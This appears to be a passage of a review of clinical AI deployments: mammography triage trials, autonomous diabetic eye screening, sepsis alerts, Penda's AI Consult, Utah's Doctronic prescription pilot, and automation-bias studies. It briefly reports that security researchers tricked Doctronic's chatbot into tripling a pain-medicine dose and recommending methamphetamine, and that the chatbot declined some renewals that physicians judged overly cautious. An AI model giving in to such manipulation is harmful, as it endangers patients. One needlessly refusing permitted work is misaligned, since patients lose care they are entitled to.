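Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive. Some interval cancers grow quickly after a scan that was truly normal, but Lång and colleagues cite research in which 20–30% of them had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

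The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would be acceptable if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. There were 12% fewer, 82 compared with 93, but the difference is not statistically significant, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. A standard calculation from the two counts gives a plausible range from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial is therefore good evidence that halving the number of readings did not do much harm, and weaker evidence that AI prevented interval cancers.

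Lund University also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive types in the AI group. This reduction would matter more to patients than the total, but it is based on even fewer cases.

The table's figures give a sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening finds) of 80.5% for radiologists with AI (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). The gain is statistically significant. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

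However, screening with AI found 76 more cancers while interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the others may be cancers that radiologists would have found at the next screening, in which case the women benefit from earlier treatment. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found that AI did not increase the number of low-grade "in situ" cancers, the non-invasive kind least likely to spread. Results from the next round of screening would help show how many of the extra cancers were worth finding.

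### PRAIM: an alert after the radiologist has decided

The German PRAIM study used a different order of reading. Its results, published in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), cover 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The study's 119 radiologists could use their ordinary software or a viewer made by Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of their two radiologists used Vara's viewer.

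The viewer tagged the least suspicious scans, about 59% of those in the AI group, as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag before reading. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read such a scan without help. If they judged it unsuspicious, the viewer displayed an alert, highlighted the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

The safety net applied to 3,959 examinations. In 1,726 of them the radiologist had already found the scan suspicious, so no alert appeared. The other 2,233 went as follows:

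| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Alert shown | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the assessment | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists changed their minds after 48% of alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim may be too strong, because a second radiologist also read each scan and might have caught some of them. But the 204 were 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, so the alerts probably made a real difference.

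The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Follow-up over two to three years should show whether they avoided needless recalls or missed more cancers.

An alert that comes after the first judgment cannot influence that judgment, which should limit automation bias. Radiologists see the "normal" tag before they judge the scan, so it can influence them. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with the tag, compared with 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. They could still disagree with the tag, and they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged normal. They also recalled 1,885 women in that group who did not have cancer.

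Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the software's results from radiologists during the first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how a scan with a high enough score went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers in ScreenTrustCAD than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls. Hiding the results at first also guards against wrong AI suggestions, which have misled radiologists in experiments.

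### Why PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI

PRAIM's main results are estimates from a statistical model. By these estimates, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Recalls were slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The rates actually observed were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, and recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4.

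The model was necessary because radiologists chose which software to use for each scan. Some used Vara's viewer to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. One practical reason was that enlarging all four images at once helps with difficult scans, and Vara's viewer could not do this for much of the study. This habit gave the AI group more easy scans and fewer cancers to find.

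The effect is visible when scans with and without the tag are counted separately:

| Cancers found per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Scans tagged normal | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| All other scans | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| All scans | 6.4 | 6.0 |

Among scans not tagged normal, radiologists in the AI group found 25% more cancers. The overall difference is much smaller because the AI group had a larger share of scans tagged normal, which contain almost no cancers.

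Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists read each scan. They gave the most weight to cases that could easily have ended up in either group. The method is sensible, but it can correct only for differences the researchers have measured. For instance, if a radiologist also switched software because a scan looked difficult at first glance, the adjustment might not fully remove the effect.

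The recall result depends especially on the adjustment. Recalls were more common in the AI group both for scans tagged normal and for the others, so adjusting for the tag alone would not show an advantage for AI. The advantage appears only after the statistical model also accounts for differences between radiologists.

The researchers tested their method with a pretend intervention that should have had no effect, and the estimated difference was only 0.8%. But the margin of error ran from about −10% to +12%, so this result does not rule out a moderate bias.

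MASAI avoided this problem because a computer assigned each scan to a group after the X-ray, and radiologists could not move hard cases to the other group. PRAIM still provides evidence that MASAI lacks, because it covered many more radiologists, five makes of X-ray machine and ordinary working habits. For example, some radiologists used AI mainly for the scans it classed as normal.

### Diabetic eye screening without a human reader

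Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best when doctors find the damage early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. A program called IDx-DR lets an ordinary doctor's surgery check for this damage without an eye specialist. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

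A staff member photographs each eye twice. The software checks the quality of the photographs within seconds and can prompt staff to retake them or use drops to widen the pupils. It then looks for signs such as tiny bleeds and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. If so, the patient should see a specialist, and if not, they should have another check in a year.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Its developer employed some of the researchers. Existing staff took the photographs for the software after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and an independent reading centre graded them without relying on the software.

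Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173, including all 16 with the most advanced form, and missed 25. It also flagged 65 of the 621 patients who did not need a referral. After statistical adjustment, it detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of the others. Both rates exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA.

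The system misses about one case in eight, but eye doctors also miss many. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which specialists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Even an imperfect examination benefits a patient who would otherwise have had none.

A specialist might notice other problems, however. Eleven patients in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. It was designed to detect a different disease, so these omissions did not count as errors, but nobody else was checking the photographs.

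### What happens to unreadable photographs

In the trial, the software could not grade 33 patients (4%) because of poor image quality. Ten of them had more than mild disease, so treating unreadable results as normal would have been dangerous. Johns Hopkins Medicine in the US refers patients to an eye specialist after either a positive or an unreadable result, according to Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*.

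That rule keeps patients safe, but it can send many of them to specialists. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes the software's use on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. The software graded only 63.4% of them. Staff could not get images of 10.5%, and the software rejected the images of the remaining 26.1%.

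The German researchers did not use eye drops or let staff retake photographs that the software had rejected. In the American trial, only 64.7% of patients had four usable photographs at the first attempt, and retakes and drops raised the share with a result to 96%. So the two studies may differ mainly in how much staff did to get usable photographs, although the German patients were in hospital and many had had diabetes-related eye treatment.

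If the German hospital had referred everyone whose result was unreadable or whom the software graded as having moderate or severe disease, 54% of patients would have gone to a specialist. The software worked least well for patients who were older or had small pupils or cataracts. The patients it could grade were 46 years old on average, while those with unusable or missing images were over 60.

When the software did give a grade, it matched the specialist's dilated eye examination in 54.2% of cases. It rated the disease as more severe than the specialist did in 41% and less severe in 4.8%. Hunfeld and colleagues argue, fairly, that overrating does not endanger patients, but it uses up specialists' time. The software was much better at identifying severe disease, with a sensitivity of 94.4%.

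Recent primary care figures are more encouraging. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta 2026) reports that 93.6% of screenings in one deployment succeeded and only 1.56% required eye drops. Staff referred 27.2% of patients to a specialist. The cost per diagnosed case was about 52% lower than with ordinary referrals, mostly because patients and their carers spent less time and money.

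### Who is liable when no doctor reads the image

When a radiologist confirms or rejects an AI suggestion, most legal experts still hold the radiologist responsible, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. This matches the radiologist's formal authority. A family doctor who uses IDx-DR has no comparable role, because they do not interpret the photographs and may not know how.

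The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an exceptional arrangement. The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, argues in *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, published by the American Medical Association (AMA), that doctors using the system outsource the decision and should not be liable for its performance. He notes that this position is now AMA policy.

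The doctor can still be at fault for ignoring a correct result. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, identify this as the main malpractice risk for doctors who use such systems. The group, which includes Abràmoff, expects courts to favour a doctor who followed a well-tested system that turned out to be wrong, but says only actual lawsuits will settle the question. If courts take this view, a doctor will have a legal reason to agree with the software, whether or not its maker has accepted liability.

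### Automatic reports on normal chest X-rays

Saenz and colleagues note that the European Union has approved a system called ChestLink to write reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The main safeguard is that it may report only X-rays it classifies as normal, so a radiologist must read the rest. This protects patients from false alarms, but not from a missed tumour in an X-ray that the software wrongly classifies as normal.

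PRAIM gives some idea of how this trade-off might work in breast screening. Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if radiologists had not read any scan tagged normal. Screening in the AI group would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those scans, but the group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate 15% lower. The change would have saved more than half of all readings.

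Such a programme would find more cancers overall than standard double reading, but it would miss some that a radiologist would have seen. The women with those cancers might reasonably object that nobody had looked at their scans.

### Missed disease and false alarms

The designs differ most in what happens after the software makes a mistake:

| Design | If the software misses disease | If the software raises a false alarm |
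|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Usually one radiologist reads the scan, knowing that it has a lower score | Radiologists can dismiss it, and two read the highest-scoring scans |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists read the scan, but may have seen a "normal" tag | A radiologist or the consensus group can dismiss it |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Radiologists read the scan without seeing the software's opinion | A consensus discussion can dismiss it |
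| ChestLink | No radiologist reads an X-ray that the software reports as normal | A radiologist reads the X-ray |
| IDx-DR | Nobody reads the photographs, and the next chance is usually a year later | A specialist examines the patient |

In every design, a person can correct a false alarm before treatment begins. Protection against missed disease varies much more and is weakest where no person looks at the image. Missed cases there are also the hardest to discover, because a patient with a normal result has no reason to ask for another opinion.

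Specialists could recheck a random sample of cleared images, but the sample would need to be large. If one in 5,000 cleared mammograms contained a cancer that a radiologist could see, which was the rate among MASAI's low-scoring scans, a check of 1,000 would probably find none.

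## Alerts, advice and prescription renewals in patient care

A radiologist opens a mammogram to judge it, so a risk score arrives at a useful moment. On a hospital ward, an automatic warning usually interrupts a nurse or doctor who is busy with something else. If most warnings are false, staff learn to dismiss them. Even good advice has little effect if it arrives after the clinician has told the patient what the treatment will be. Some newer software does the whole task, and a doctor then approves the result or checks a sample of results later.

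### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes an outside evaluation in which the model flagged only 33% of patients with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff had to check about eight alerts to find one real case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's accuracy also varied between hospitals, with areas under the curve ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

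Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Ignoring many of them may have been sensible, since nurses who stop work for every alert will usually find nothing, but they cannot pick out the true alerts if they no longer read them.

Some correct alerts probably gave doctors no new information, because the model used antibiotics as a predictor and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. According to the commentary, the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% with data from before they ordered a blood culture.

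### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They set the thresholds so that each version would flag 60% of patients with sepsis.

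| Range across the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, but at least about three-quarters of the patients it flags still do not have sepsis. Based on the published rates, it would flag about 19% of visits at the University of Michigan and 5% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The software also recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. If every score above the threshold produced an alert, staff would have to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one followed by sepsis within four hours. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeat alerts.

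The 60% figure leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. With them included, the model would have given advance warning of only about 42% of cases.

Hospitals also cannot safely copy each other's settings. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed many more patients with Emory's threshold. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

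### TREWS and prompt confirmation

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, prompts clinicians to record whether they think the patient has sepsis. After clinicians gave feedback, its developers changed the version at one hospital to send an alert only after a sign of organ trouble. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits, or about one alert for every 15 visits. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases.

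A clinician who opened a TREWS alert therefore had a more than one-in-three chance of finding sepsis, which is a good reason to keep opening them. The comparison with Epic is rough because the studies defined a correct alert differently. Waiting for signs of organ trouble before alerting also makes an alert more likely to be correct, but leaves clinicians less time to act.

The best-known evidence that TREWS saves lives compares patients by how quickly a clinician responded to an alert. The hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted within three hours than when they did not. Patients in both groups had alerts, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without TREWS. Another review, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, nevertheless presents the result as proof that introducing TREWS reduced deaths.

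The two groups of patients may also have differed from the start. In the invented example below, 1,000 patients have sepsis and the alert has no effect on anyone's survival. Clinicians recognise typical symptoms sooner than confusing ones, and patients with confusing symptoms are more likely to die.

| | Confirmed promptly | Deaths | Not confirmed promptly | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical symptoms (10% die) | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
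| Confusing symptoms (20% die) | 200 | 40 | 300 | 60 |
| All patients | 600 | 80 (13.3%) | 400 | 70 (17.5%) |

Prompt confirmation appears to cut deaths by 4.2 percentage points, even though the alert had no effect. A busy ward could produce the same pattern, because overworked staff are late both to answer alerts and to treat patients. If clinicians instead respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, the comparison will understate any benefit. Statistical adjustment helps only if the hospital's records capture these differences.

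Random assignment would avoid the problem. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% of those given standard care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a combined analysis of 18 studies, found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alert systems of various kinds. TREWS plausibly helps, but the 3.3-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much.

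### How AI Consult checks a clinician's work

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in the Nairobi area. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. In February 2024 Penda gave them AI Consult, a tool that produced advice from a language model when they clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often did not follow correct advice.

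In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs without a click. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

1. The clinician fills in part of the patient's electronic record, such as the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines.
2. When the clinician moves on to another field, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, along with a summary of relevant medical guidelines.
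3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.
5. After a red warning, the clinician can change the plan or leave it as it is. If the clinician changes it, the model checks the record again.

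The clinician makes every decision. When a red warning appears, the clinician must look at the advice but does not have to follow it. As with the safety net in Germany's PRAIM study, the clinician forms a view before the software gives feedback on it.

Penda found that the timing of the check mattered a great deal. It first ran the check when a patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Penda therefore moved the check to when the clinician finishes a field.

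The designers also had to decide which problems should interrupt clinicians. They set missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, to trigger a red warning because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. They relaxed the rules on medical histories after early versions produced too many warnings about missing details. They added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

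### The study of nearly 40,000 visits

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The final comparison included 57 clinicians with access and 49 without. The software also ran for clinicians without access, but it recorded its responses without displaying them. The researchers treated the first month as a settling-in period and based their main results on visits from March onwards.

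A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the study's published reductions.

| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Visits with a treatment error | 57% | 49% | 13% |

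The panel judged that clinicians with the tool still made a treatment error in about half of visits. Its standards were somewhat subjective, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. The panel also judged only written records, so some of the gain might reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Many common illnesses also clear up within a week whatever the clinician does, so a follow-up call may not detect the benefit of a better diagnosis. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

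OpenAI funded the study, employed several of its authors, helped analyze and report the results, and chose the physician raters. Penda employed most of the other authors. Random assignment and blind rating make it harder for these interests to distort the results, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the product would be valuable.

### Why clinicians began to act on red warnings

Penda tracked its "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red warning still on at least one part of the record. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, although only one group could see the warnings, so the pop-ups had made almost no difference to what clinicians did.

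Penda then changed how it ran the tool. Engineers fixed slow responses, which had sometimes made the advice arrive too late. Experienced colleagues coached clinicians, who also learned to write up visits while the patient was still there. Managers told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

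The tool's measured benefit grew at the same time, from a 4.3% reduction in treatment errors in the first month, which was too small to distinguish from chance, to 12.7% afterwards. Penda made several changes at once and did not test them separately, so the study cannot show which one mattered most. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer warnings, and the share of their visits that started with a red response fell from 45% to 35%. This suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes before the software checked their work.

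Ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rate is risky, however, because a clinician who rightly rejects a bad warning gets a worse score. This creates a milder form of the pressure that UnitedHealth's care coordinators allegedly faced when their patients' stays differed from a prediction. Penda described its approach as positive encouragement, and its reviewers found the red warnings generally sound.

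The physician ratings suggest that the warnings were informative but often wrong. The table covers both groups, including the visits when clinicians could not see the colour.

| Last response | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The panel judged more than half of the diagnoses with a final red warning acceptable. A clinician who cleared every red warning to improve their ranking would therefore sometimes have abandoned a reasonable diagnosis. A third of the treatments that received a green tick contained an error. Penda could reduce the risk of clinicians abandoning reasonable diagnoses by having physicians review a sample of rejected warnings and removing justified rejections from clinicians' scores.

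### Utah: a chatbot that renews prescriptions

Unlike AI Consult, which comments on a clinician's plan, a chatbot in Utah makes the plan itself. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in renewal decisions.

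The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. It lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The chatbot can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot prescribe controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. A request goes through these steps:

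1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or prescription label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records.
3. The chatbot asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. If the software finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to the patient's pharmacy, marked as AI-generated. In the first phase, a physician must approve it before it goes out.

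The software must pass the case to a physician if the request falls outside medical guidelines, the case is complex, the information conflicts or the patient may have a complication. It must also do so if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
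| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Only phase one has a human in the loop. In phase two, a physician may notice a mistake only after the patient has started taking the tablets. In phase three, physicians would find at most a tenth of all mistakes, even if they caught every one in their sample.

Phase one is also too small to rule out rare serious errors. Even if physicians found none among 250 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. The state says Doctronic must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase, so reaching 250 patients is not enough.

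Under the agreement, the state also will not discipline a provider for relying on the AI if the provider is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A doctor's name could therefore appear on a prescription that the doctor made no decision about.

### The first five months in Utah

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It declined to renew in the other 28% and handed those cases over. Physicians thought this was right in 69% of them and overly cautious in the rest.

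Out of every 1,000 requests, physicians would accept about 655 of the 720 recommended renewals and ask for more information about the other 65. A second physician then reviewed the questioned cases. Doctronic reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. This figure is biased in the software's favor because the second physician could approve renewals that the first had questioned, but nobody rechecked the ones the first had approved.

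The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the chatbot had collected. If it failed to ask an important question, the physician might not have noticed. The state has begun an independent review. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could respond to the overly cautious cases by tuning the system to approve more requests. If it does, the agreement rates from the stricter version will no longer describe the system in use.

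About three months after the Doctronic pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. According to Doctronic's analysis, disagreements between the software and physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

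Security researchers had also tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a patient's dose of pain medicine and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The renewal system has separate safeguards and cannot dispense controlled drugs, so this does not show that a Utah patient could obtain the tripled dose or methamphetamine.

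### Physicians' objections and the state's replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that members "were essentially told" they had no say. It also reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor.

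The board also worried that patients without regular contact with a physician might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. This objection is serious even if Doctronic's software never makes an obvious mistake, because the software can only renew the old prescription or refer the patient. A doctor who renews a prescription can notice that the patient no longer needs the drug or would do better on another.

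Utah refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that patients must see a physician, in person or remotely, at regular intervals. It also states that medical professionals had vetted the plan, and it invites the board to examine the results. These safeguards address concerns about immediate harm better than concerns about later phases, when prescriptions will be issued before a physician reviews them. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the board to oppose that change until independent evidence shows it is safe.

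Officials and critics also disagreed about medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but it does not reliably include laboratory results or new diagnoses. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued that human prescribers often have no more information than this. Doctors approve batches of refill requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already provide an emergency refill from pharmacy records alone. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or have a free remote appointment, but let them decline both. It feared that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah adults.

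The comparison with ordinary practice is only partly fair because, as the office acknowledged, an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them. The office also argued that full records matter less because the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that is cited in the same memorandum as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant.

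The office accepted some of the physicians' criticisms. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding questions about bleeding before the software could renew certain blood thinners. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a claim in its terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop applying a damages cap, which could be as low as $200, to renewals under the pilot.

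The state and the board have since formed a joint working group. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Utah's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

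## How working with AI output changes the reviewer's judgment

Utah's prescription pilot depends on physicians noticing when the chatbot is wrong. Several research groups have tested how well people catch such errors by giving them advice with deliberate mistakes. Others have studied whether people who work with AI for months become worse at doing the same task without it.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

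*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They believed that an AI system had suggested a rating for each scan, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

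| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital that checked its radiologists only on such cases could not have told which of them would catch a wrong suggestion.

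The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the 40 scans. Inexperienced readers corrected 19.8% of the wrong suggestions (*d*) and gave a wrong rating in 20.3% of cases where the suggestion was right (*f*). By the formula for errors after review, about 38% of their ratings were wrong, compared with 29% for the very experienced readers. The inexperienced readers therefore did worse than if they had accepted every suggestion, and the very experienced readers did barely better.

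The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out that the radiologists did not also read the scans without suggestions. If the 12 scans were difficult, the radiologists might have got many of them wrong anyway.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The numbers are small, but they show false marks leading some readers to misjudge scans they would otherwise have rated correctly.

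People may also look less carefully when the software reports nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at these scans less often and for less time. Telling radiologists they can disagree with the AI would not help much if they never saw the tumour.

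### Doctors with flawed chatbot advice

Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part in a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

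Physicians who received unchanged advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors in some cases. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Both groups received sound advice on three of the cases, so if the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. There was no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the training helped, but it did not fully protect them.

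The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. Suppose doctors diagnose 65% of cases correctly alone, 85% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. Their accuracy is then 30 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, but only 10 points lower than with no advice. In this invented example, doctors would do better with the software than without it if its advice was right more than a third of the time. Automation bias can therefore be strong even where a tool improves care overall, as AI Consult appears to have done in Nairobi.

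### Advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer may also accept some outputs and question others, depending on whom they concern. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, from either an algorithm or a human expert. The second and third experiments also tested for selective adherence, in which people follow a prediction more readily when it matches a stereotype about an ethnic group.

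| Study | Participants | Deferred more to an algorithm than to an expert? | Deferred more when advice fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | No evidence | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 citizens | No evidence | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No evidence | No evidence |

In study 2, participants showed about as much prejudice when the advice came from an algorithm as when it came from an expert.

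The negative results on automation bias are narrower than they may appear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust algorithms more than human experts, so participants who followed wrong advice from both equally often would count as showing no automation bias, although they would be poor reviewers.

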